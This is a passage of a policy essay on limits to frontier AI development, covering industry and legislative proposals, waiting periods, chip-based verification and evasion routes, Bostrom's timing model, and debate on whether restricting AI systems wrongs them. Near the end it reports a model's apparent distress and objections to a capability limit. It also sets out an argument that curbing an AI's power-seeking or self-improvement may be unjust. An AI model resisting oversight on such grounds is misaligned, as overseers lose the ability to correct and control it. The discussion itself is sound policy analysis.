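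Google's behavior looks different. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile write-up of Amodei's essay and not a strong source, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A skeptic quoted by Scientific American earlier in the year said Elon Musk, who runs xAI, "would never slow down". Musk has since joined the calls for more government oversight, but he can do that without slowing xAI down.

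The second table probably describes OpenAI and Anthropic fairly well for short pauses. There is little public evidence that it describes Google or xAI, and one company whose incentives match the first game is enough to make the others resume racing.

### What the proposals would limit

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI each published a plan. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow. The first limit would build on Pachocki's proposal about perplexity and monitoring.

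Tying the limit to human capability creates a loophole. If "human capability" includes what people can do with AI tools, then every permitted model makes people more capable and raises the limit for the next one. The post also names no enforcer and no penalty, so the limit works only if the companies are in an assurance game.

Amodei wants a law. His outline has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally.
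- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to improve its successors.
- The government could block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The fourth and fifth parts are the nearest to a ceiling. An agency could extend the wait, and the power to block would cover training and internal use as well as public release. The effect of that power depends heavily on how much danger would justify a block. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* describes a confidential draft bill that Anthropic wrote in October, which set the threshold at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.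 Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* adds that only the Commerce Department could have blocked a model.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from September, would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal department has rules in place. The ban's wording matters, and there are two published versions. In the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the ban covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. In the bill's summary, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, it covers systems that "match or exceed"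 human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

The first version sets the ceiling above human level and the second at human level, but neither specifies which humans are meant. If the comparison is with a typical adult, a prosecutor could argue that today's best models already match people across a broad range of tasks. If it is with the best specialist in each field, even much stronger models might be legal. The phrase about easy modification is a sensible addition because it would cover a model whose dangerous skills are blocked only by refusals that are easy to remove.

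MIRI's draft treaty and Aguirre's scheme both use the compute thresholds already described. The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Aguirre would also require licenses for systems below his cap, and developers would have to prove more in advance the more their systems combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. If a system is strong in all three, its developer would be liable for harm even without negligence. Amodei would keep ordinary liability, under which a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care.

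Liability is a weaker deterrent when the possible harm exceeds what a company can pay. A company worth $1 trillion that risks causing $10 trillion of damage can lose at most a tenth of that amount, so it will take too many risks. This is a good argument for Aguirre's licenses and hard cap, which apply before anything goes wrong.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who decides | On a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
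| OpenAI | How far AI exceeds people | Developers, by agreement | Nothing specified |
| Amodei | Unsafe models, and early use of new models in AI research | A government agency | The agency can block training or use |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence, and for now all advanced development | A new federal department | Dissolution of the company, up to 20 years in prison |
| MIRI draft treaty | Training compute and some research | A coalition of states | Protective action by members, up to disabling data centers |
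| Aguirre | Compute, with licenses below the cap | National regulators | Strict liability, loss of permission |

### How much a waiting period slows things down

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. While the new model waits, the old one goes on helping with research, so the company doesn't lose the whole period. If the new model makes research $s$ times as fast as the old one does, a wait of $w$ days costs

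$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days of research at the new speed. With $s = 1.5$, a 90-day wait costs 30 days. With $s = 3$, it costs 60. The rule therefore gets stricter by itself as the jumps between models get bigger, which is when people would most want it to.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions, and they assume the rule covers every small improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous.

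It is generous because Amodei's wait applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". Ten updates that each make research 5% faster together make it 63% faster, and a company might be able to argue that none of them was significant. Exemptions are another weak point. The 14-day version Anthropic has adopted for itself exempts safety work, but safety researchers run many of the same experiments as everyone else.

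Critics thought 14 days was absurdly short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the level he fears. Six waits total 84 days, but by the formula above they would delay progress by only 28 days if each new model made research 50% faster. Lifland estimates that the same rule would cause a delay of two to four weeks, but still considers it worth having, partly as practice.

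### Checking that others comply

In an assurance game, each side will keep to a limit only if it is confident that the others will too. MIRI's draft treaty assumes that the United States and China won't trust each other's promises, so it relies on tracking chips and checking how their owners use them.

Counting chips is the easiest part. Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each one as it leaves and follow it to a registered data center. The total puts an upper bound on how much training a country can do, except that it leaves out chips sold before the counting began. Scher and colleagues devote an appendix to finding those. Where chips end up is already a concern. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) mentions fears that Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached Beijing. Amodei backs three bills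 to tighten controls on chips and the equipment for making them.

Data centers are visible if they are big enough. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per chip, reaching Aguirre's cap of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 100 days takes about 116,000 H100s. Allowing 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling, that is about 160 megawatts, as much as a small city uses, and nobody can hide a data center that size from satellites or the power company. Reaching MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> in the same time takes about 116 chips drawing 160 kilowatts, and they would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

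The stricter limit is thus about a thousand times harder to monitor from outside, which is why the treaty would let people keep no more than 16 chips unmonitored. But eight owners with 16 chips each could in principle link them secretly and finish a banned run in about three months. Slow connections between the sites would make the run take longer, but researchers are working on training methods that need less communication.

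Inspectors inside a data center still have to find out what the chips are doing. Network traffic can help, because conventional training moves much more data between chips than answering customers' questions does. But traffic is a poor way to detect reinforcement learning, because the model spends most of its time writing out attempts at problems, which looks a lot like serving customers.

To check a particular run, inspectors can ask the developer to save the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the data used in between. They then pick some intervals at random, repeat the training on hardware they trust, and compare the results. If a fraction $f$ of the intervals is false and they check $k$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is

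$$1 - (1-f)^k$$

If 5% of the intervals reported for a training run are false, repeating 60 of them at random catches the cheating about 95% of the time. In a run with 10,000 intervals, that means repeating only 0.6% of the work. However, this only tests the runs that a developer declares, so inspectors also have to count the chips and check that the declared runs account for all the time on all of them.

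None of these methods can detect a better algorithm that exists only on a whiteboard. The treaty's restrictions on research would therefore have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and the threat of punishment. Amodei's waiting period has a similar weakness, because an inspector would need to know what people used a model for.

Evaluators inside the company could find that out if the company let them. thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet given its evaluators the full access of an employee, because both have trade secrets to protect. If companies are this guarded with evaluators they invited, they will be more guarded with inspectors from a rival state.

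### What happened in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. This is what the first table would lead us to expect, since a company that stops alone puts itself at a serious disadvantage when rivals are close, and Amodei says that leading US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

OpenAI paused some of its work in August and September, then halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, so the hold on new products lasted two months at most.

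Anthropic acted in November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, paused general releases of new frontier models, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others would follow.

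Amodei says that no security incident prompted the delay. If so, the delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pause was. The company had dropped its pledge to pause nine months earlier, so the delay also suggests that managers' judgment at the time matters more than their written commitments. That is much more encouraging while the managers are worried than it would be if they stopped worrying.

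The delay probably had little effect on capability. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland used a model to estimate that the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both could be right, because Anthropic may lose customers to a rival with a newer model while its researchers keep improving methods they can use when pretraining begins.

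The cost to Anthropic's investors was also hard to see. The company had raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, and its shares rose about 8% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests investors did not think a six-week delay would be ruinous. Skeptics explain the rise by arguing that Anthropic's warnings about its own product are good for its business. Scientific American noted that an earlier call for a pause came days after the company filed to go public.

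The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, shows how far companies are willing to cooperate. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei welcomed it but warned that even one company backing out of its commitments would be enough to endanger the public. An accord without penalties does nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, but it might help a little in an assurance game, because auditors can report which companies are keeping their word.

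The United States and China have agreed to even less. After a summit in September, they set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI. The channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, as hotlines do for nuclear weapons, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

### The case against limits

Some opponents think limits are undesirable. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Trump at the United Nations: "We will only encourage superintelligence." He has also argued that strict rules would let China catch up. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the Sanders and Casar bill is unlikely to pass with the president opposed and Republicans in control of Congress.

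Others worry more about the regulators. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the leading companies to write rules that keep newcomers out. His first objection applies to any regulator that can block a product, and the usual safeguards are courts and published procedures. Amodei does ask for a defined administrative process, though Lifland doubts that the science of risk assessment is good enough to avoid contested judgment calls. The second objection is weaker against rules that apply only to the most expensive models, because any company with the money to train one can also pay for lawyers.

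*Governance of superintelligence*, an older OpenAI post by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, makes the best-known argument that limits can't work. It says that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail, because the cost of building superintelligence falls every year and more groups are trying. Two of the three have now signed a post that says they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. The posts are compatible only if the earlier claim was too pessimistic or they can't act on the new preference.

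Training the most advanced AI systems today requires a data center large enough for anyone to see. Better training methods will shrink the data center needed, so a limit will be much easier to enforce in its first years than later. This is more a reason to use those years well than a reason not to have a limit.

China is the hardest case for both sides. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. Lifland estimates that the waiting period would delay the most powerful systems by 3.5 to 5 months, which is more than half of a six-month lead but less than half of a 12-month one. Amodei proposes lengthening the lead by cutting off China's supply of chips, its remote access to data centers and its ability to distill American models.

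Lifland thinks this gives too little time, because making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development and no plausible lead is that long. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China proved determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

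The two plans differ mostly on whether China would race whatever the United States did, or would hold back if assured that the United States would too. Nobody has tested this. Export controls are the right policy in the first case. In the second, they may still be useful in bargaining, but they do nothing to provide that assurance. An offer to stop, with inspectors on both sides, would reveal more about China's preferences than another year of guessing, and the United States could withdraw it if China refused.

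## What restriction costs

An agreement to stop developing more capable AI would have serious drawbacks even if every country kept to it. Filters block harmless questions, and a company that pauses alone loses customers. Other harms fall mostly on people who have no say in the decision, such as patients, defenders of computer networks, and citizens who never get access to the strongest systems. Restrictions may also harm the AI systems themselves.

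### Benefits that arrive late

The largest loss from restriction is probably in medicine. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and aging. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, and that refusing to build it is therefore not a safe choice. He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a risky operation. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because a person who declines to play isn't already dying.

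His simplest calculation considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let $x$ be the probability that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any $x$ below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

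This compares launching now with never launching, but many proposed limits are delays. Suppose that each year of delay forfeits 1% of the value at stake. A two-year delay then pays only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. A fall from 10% to 7% would justify it, and a fall from 10% to 9% would not. (The exact figure is slightly below two points, because waiting forfeits nothing in the cases where an early launch would have ended in catastrophe.)

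Bostrom also works out how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. If $p_0$ is the risk today, $r$ the rate at which it falls, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best delay is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1400, it gives these delays:

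| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% of itself a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

A long delay makes sense only when safety research is moderately effective, because waiting is pointless if the research barely helps and a short wait is enough if it helps a lot.

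The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. Its death rate of 1/40 would mean about 200 million deaths a year, whereas the actual 170,000 a day comes to 62 million, or 0.76% of the world's population. The higher rate gives the right average lifespan, but it moves many deaths from later decades into the next few years. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by two percentage points, which far outweighs the deaths of 0.76% of the population. Correcting the death rate would turn the table's eight months into several years. In the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

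Delay also harms some people much more than others. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year, so a two-year delay is worthwhile for her if it lowers the risk from AI by 0.14 percentage points. For a patient with a 5% chance of dying each year, it would have to lower that risk by about ten percentage points. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable, and that giving extra weight to the worst off favors launching sooner.

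The benefit lost to a limit depends on what the limit still allows. If narrow medical systems like AlphaFold could deliver half the benefit in the meantime, the yearly loss in the 1% example would halve, and a two-year delay would need to lower the risk by only one percentage point to be worthwhile. A breakthrough against aging would matter even more, because most people now alive could then wait decades and still benefit.

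A pause that becomes permanent forfeits all the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom points out that the people in charge at any given time may be neither very old nor very sick, and so may always prefer to wait a little longer. If a two-year pause has a 5% chance of becoming permanent, it has to lower the risk of catastrophe by about seven percentage points, instead of two, to be worthwhile. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but that a single international body could keep extending a pause indefinitely.

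The mathematician Olle Häggström is appalled by Bostrom's whole approach. In *Full speed ahead!*, he notes that Bostrom's paper sometimes recommends launching immediately at a 95% risk of disaster, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom does make a small allowance for people valuing extra years less the more they have. The figure he takes from health economics lowers the acceptable risk in the simplest calculation from 97% to about 93%.

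Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. That seems reasonable for a decision that risks everyone's life, but patients who die during a delay may not have consented to the delay either. A vote would at least count both those patients and the people a launch would endanger, unlike a company's decision to launch or a treaty between two governments.

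### If future generations count

Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom leaves out people who don't exist yet. Bostrom openly acknowledges this, and his earlier work gave future people enormous weight.

Counting future people greatly reduces how much a delay must lower the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. A two-year delay forfeits the lives of people who die in those two years, but extinction would also prevent every later life. If future people stand to gain 999 times as much as everyone now alive, the total value at stake is 1,000 times the present generation's share. A delay that forfeits 2% of that share then forfeits only 0.002% of the total, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 50,000.

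Bostrom's own figures from 2013, which Häggström quotes, are even more extreme. Bostrom valued a cut in existential risk of one millionth of a percentage point at more than 100 million lives, which exceeds the 62 million deaths in a year of delay.

Waiting forever to launch superintelligence would also be dangerous, because something else could end civilization in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-off danger of launching against these background dangers. In such a model, one should launch once another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by no more than the chance of some other fatal disaster that year. If that chance is 0.1% a year, a two-year delay has to lower the risk from AI by about 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. This is a tenth of the two points needed when only present people count, but much more than one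 in 50,000 (0.002 points).

A person who cares only about people alive today can reasonably oppose a long delay in developing advanced AI if it brings only a small gain in safety. Someone who gives future generations close to equal weight should usually accept the delay, unless it makes some other catastrophe more likely.

### Weaker defenses

Advanced AI could help people repair software, detect epidemics and prevent wars. A pause therefore prolongs exposure to existing dangers, including those from AI systems already available. For cyberattacks, the added danger depends on whether the limit restrains attackers as much as defenders.

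Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have a 60% chance of finding any given flaw in a month. If they search independently, the attacker finds 60 flaws, 24 of which the defender misses. Now suppose a limit cuts a searcher's chance to 30%.

| Who is limited | Flaws that only the attacker finds |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 24 |
| Both | 21 |
| Only the attacker | 12 |
| Only the defender | 42 |

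A limit on everyone barely helps in this example. A limit that exempts defenders halves the danger, which is the argument for giving vetted security teams the full model. In the last row, attackers use stolen or open-weight models while honest defenders obey the filters. The numbers are invented, but the order of the last three rows holds whenever the limit makes flaws harder to find.

Many defenders will never be vetted. Volunteers maintain a lot of widely used software, and a small hospital may have one technician for all its computers. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, the public version, gives a rough idea of what it loses on technical work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the filters switched to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of attempts. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8, so it lost about 70% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8.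 These were general programming tasks, and the loss in security work is probably larger.

### A jump when the limit ends

A limit on training doesn't stop chip production or the search for better methods. Bostrom warns that unused hardware and methods could accumulate into an overhang, which would make AI leap ahead once the limit is lifted and give society no chance to get used to the systems in between. In his extreme case, the limit lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, at which point nobody can govern them.

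*From AGI to ASI* puts yearly growth at 1.5-fold from hardware, 2.5-fold from spending and 3-fold from methods. At those rates, if governments capped the compute in a training run for two years, the largest run could jump about 14-fold when the cap ended, because hardware and spending would otherwise have multiplied it by 3.75 each year. That jump equals about 13 months of ordinary growth from all three sources. Better methods wouldn't add to it, because they would already have improved the capped models. If governments banned training altogether, gains from methods would accumulate too, and the jump would be about 127-fold.

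There are reasons to expect a smaller jump. Companies might buy chips more slowly if they couldn't use them for larger models, although they would still want some to serve customers. If spending stopped growing, the 14-fold jump would shrink to little more than twofold. Methods might also improve more slowly under a cap.

Even a full jump would only bring AI to about where it would have been without the cap, and safety researchers would have had two extra years. The added danger comes from the jump's suddenness, so a regulator can reduce that danger by raising the cap in steps. If the regulator doubled the permitted compute every three months, companies would take almost two years to catch up with the old trend.

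But this works only while the regulator can enforce the cap, and companies with idle chips have a growing incentive to break it. Overhang is therefore most worrying if a limit collapses because of a war, a change of government or a rival's secret program. Overhang is a good argument for controlling chips as well as training runs, but a weaker one against limits in general.

Bostrom's preferred timing, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", avoids much of the problem. He proposes that developers build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. Safety researchers could study the real system during the pause, and he expects them to learn the most in the first weeks and months. The drawback is that somebody would hold a finished superintelligence while everyone else waited.

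### Who keeps the full version

Limits on access create a milder form of the same problem today. The public gets Fable 5, approved organizations get Mythos 5, and Anthropic decides most of the details. A company with a better model than its rivals can also use that model to improve its next one. If that makes its research 1.5 times as fast as theirs, its lead grows by six months every year. Refusing to help outsiders build frontier models protects such a lead, whatever the motive. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed Anthropic's decision to make those refusals visible but thought the company should have dropped them entirely.

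Restrictions could leave governments with more power than any company. Bostrom thinks a national pause might exempt the military, which would push AI work out of public view and toward destructive uses, and make it easier for a small group to seize power with AI's help. An international ban that covered armed forces and included inspections would avoid some of this. But a ban with no exceptions would need a strong enforcement body, which could become oppressive.

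Giving everyone the full version would spread power more evenly, but it would also let more people attack hospitals or make weapons. A better remedy is to prevent any one institution from both building the strongest system and choosing its users. An independent body could vet users by published criteria, with a right of appeal, and courts or legislators could inspect how the developer and the government use the full version. These checks would make abuse harder to hide, though they would not equalize power.

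### Whether a limit can wrong the system

The last cost exists only if AI systems can have interests of their own. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes ten ways in which making such a system safe might wrong it. Its example is Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain that a fictional company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers. The ninth way is "wrongful stunting". The company lets Emma's abilities grow only in small steps and reverses any gain that is too large. It also impairs her ability to seek power, improve herself and revise her values. It improves her memory and speed, but only to make her safer or more useful.

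Doing this to a person would be wrong. If Emma has a mind like a person's, why is it acceptable to do it to her?

Bradley and Saad argue that even a small chance that an AI system has moral status is enough to require a justification for restricting it, though nobody is wronged if it has none. They think it would be unreasonable to put the chance that Emma matters as much as a person below 1%, and a company would not be allowed to take a 1% risk of gravely harming each of its customers. The chance is harder to estimate for language models, which resemble brains much less. They cite a 2023 review which concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one that meets the leading theories' criteria. Making many copies of a system raises the stakes, though if the copies are identical, probably either all of them matter or none do.

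Another reply is that declining to create an ability differs from removing one. A school that doesn't teach virology doesn't stunt its pupils, but a school that drugged them to make them forget mathematics would. By this standard, data filtering is easier to defend than unlearning, and both are easier to defend than reversing Emma's gains. The distinction has limits, because parents who kept a child from learning to speak would wrong the child without removing any ability. But we know how a child normally develops, whereas an AI system has no normal development apart from what its developers choose, so it is unclear what they would be holding it back from.

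Developers can also argue that the limits protect others. Governments quarantine innocent people who carry a dangerous disease when the threat is serious and no milder measure would work. Bradley and Saad accept that a justification of this kind might succeed, but point out that people have often excused atrocities by appealing to the greater good. They also reject self-defense as an excuse for destroying unsafe versions of Emma, because the company knowingly created the danger. The same objection weakens the comparison with quarantine, since health officials didn't create the disease.

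They also don't think that partial or temporary limits avoid the problem. Choosing which of a person's abilities may grow still violates her autonomy, and so does making her wait. Giving Emma pleasures might compensate her, but it couldn't compensate earlier copies that the company deleted.

The challenge applies to limits on existing systems. A cap that stops developers from building a system with a mind doesn't wrong that system, because it never exists. Bradley and Saad themselves suggest a global moratorium on systems more advanced than today's leading ones, possibly with an exception for narrow tools. Here, concern for AI systems and concern for human safety favor the same policy.

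Anthropic's first, hidden limit on Fable 5's help with AI development is a small real case of limiting an existing system, since it interfered with the model's abilities while it was running. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the limit caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in deployed copies of Mythos 5. The company then tracked distress through the model's behavior and internal signals, and found no increase in the version it launched. Mythos 5 also raised several concerns when interviewed about the limit, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by the launch.

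This is weak evidence that anything suffered. A model trained on human writing can produce words of distress without feeling any, and Anthropic was assessing its own product. Mythos 5 was also unusually skeptical of its own reports about its inner states. But Anthropic could watch for these signs and change the design without giving up much. That is a sensible precaution if there is even a small chance that the signs reflect real suffering.

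According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 preferred the visible replacement, though it still had some concerns. Passing a request to another model doesn't impair the first model's reasoning, so it is harder to argue that this kind of limit stunts the model.
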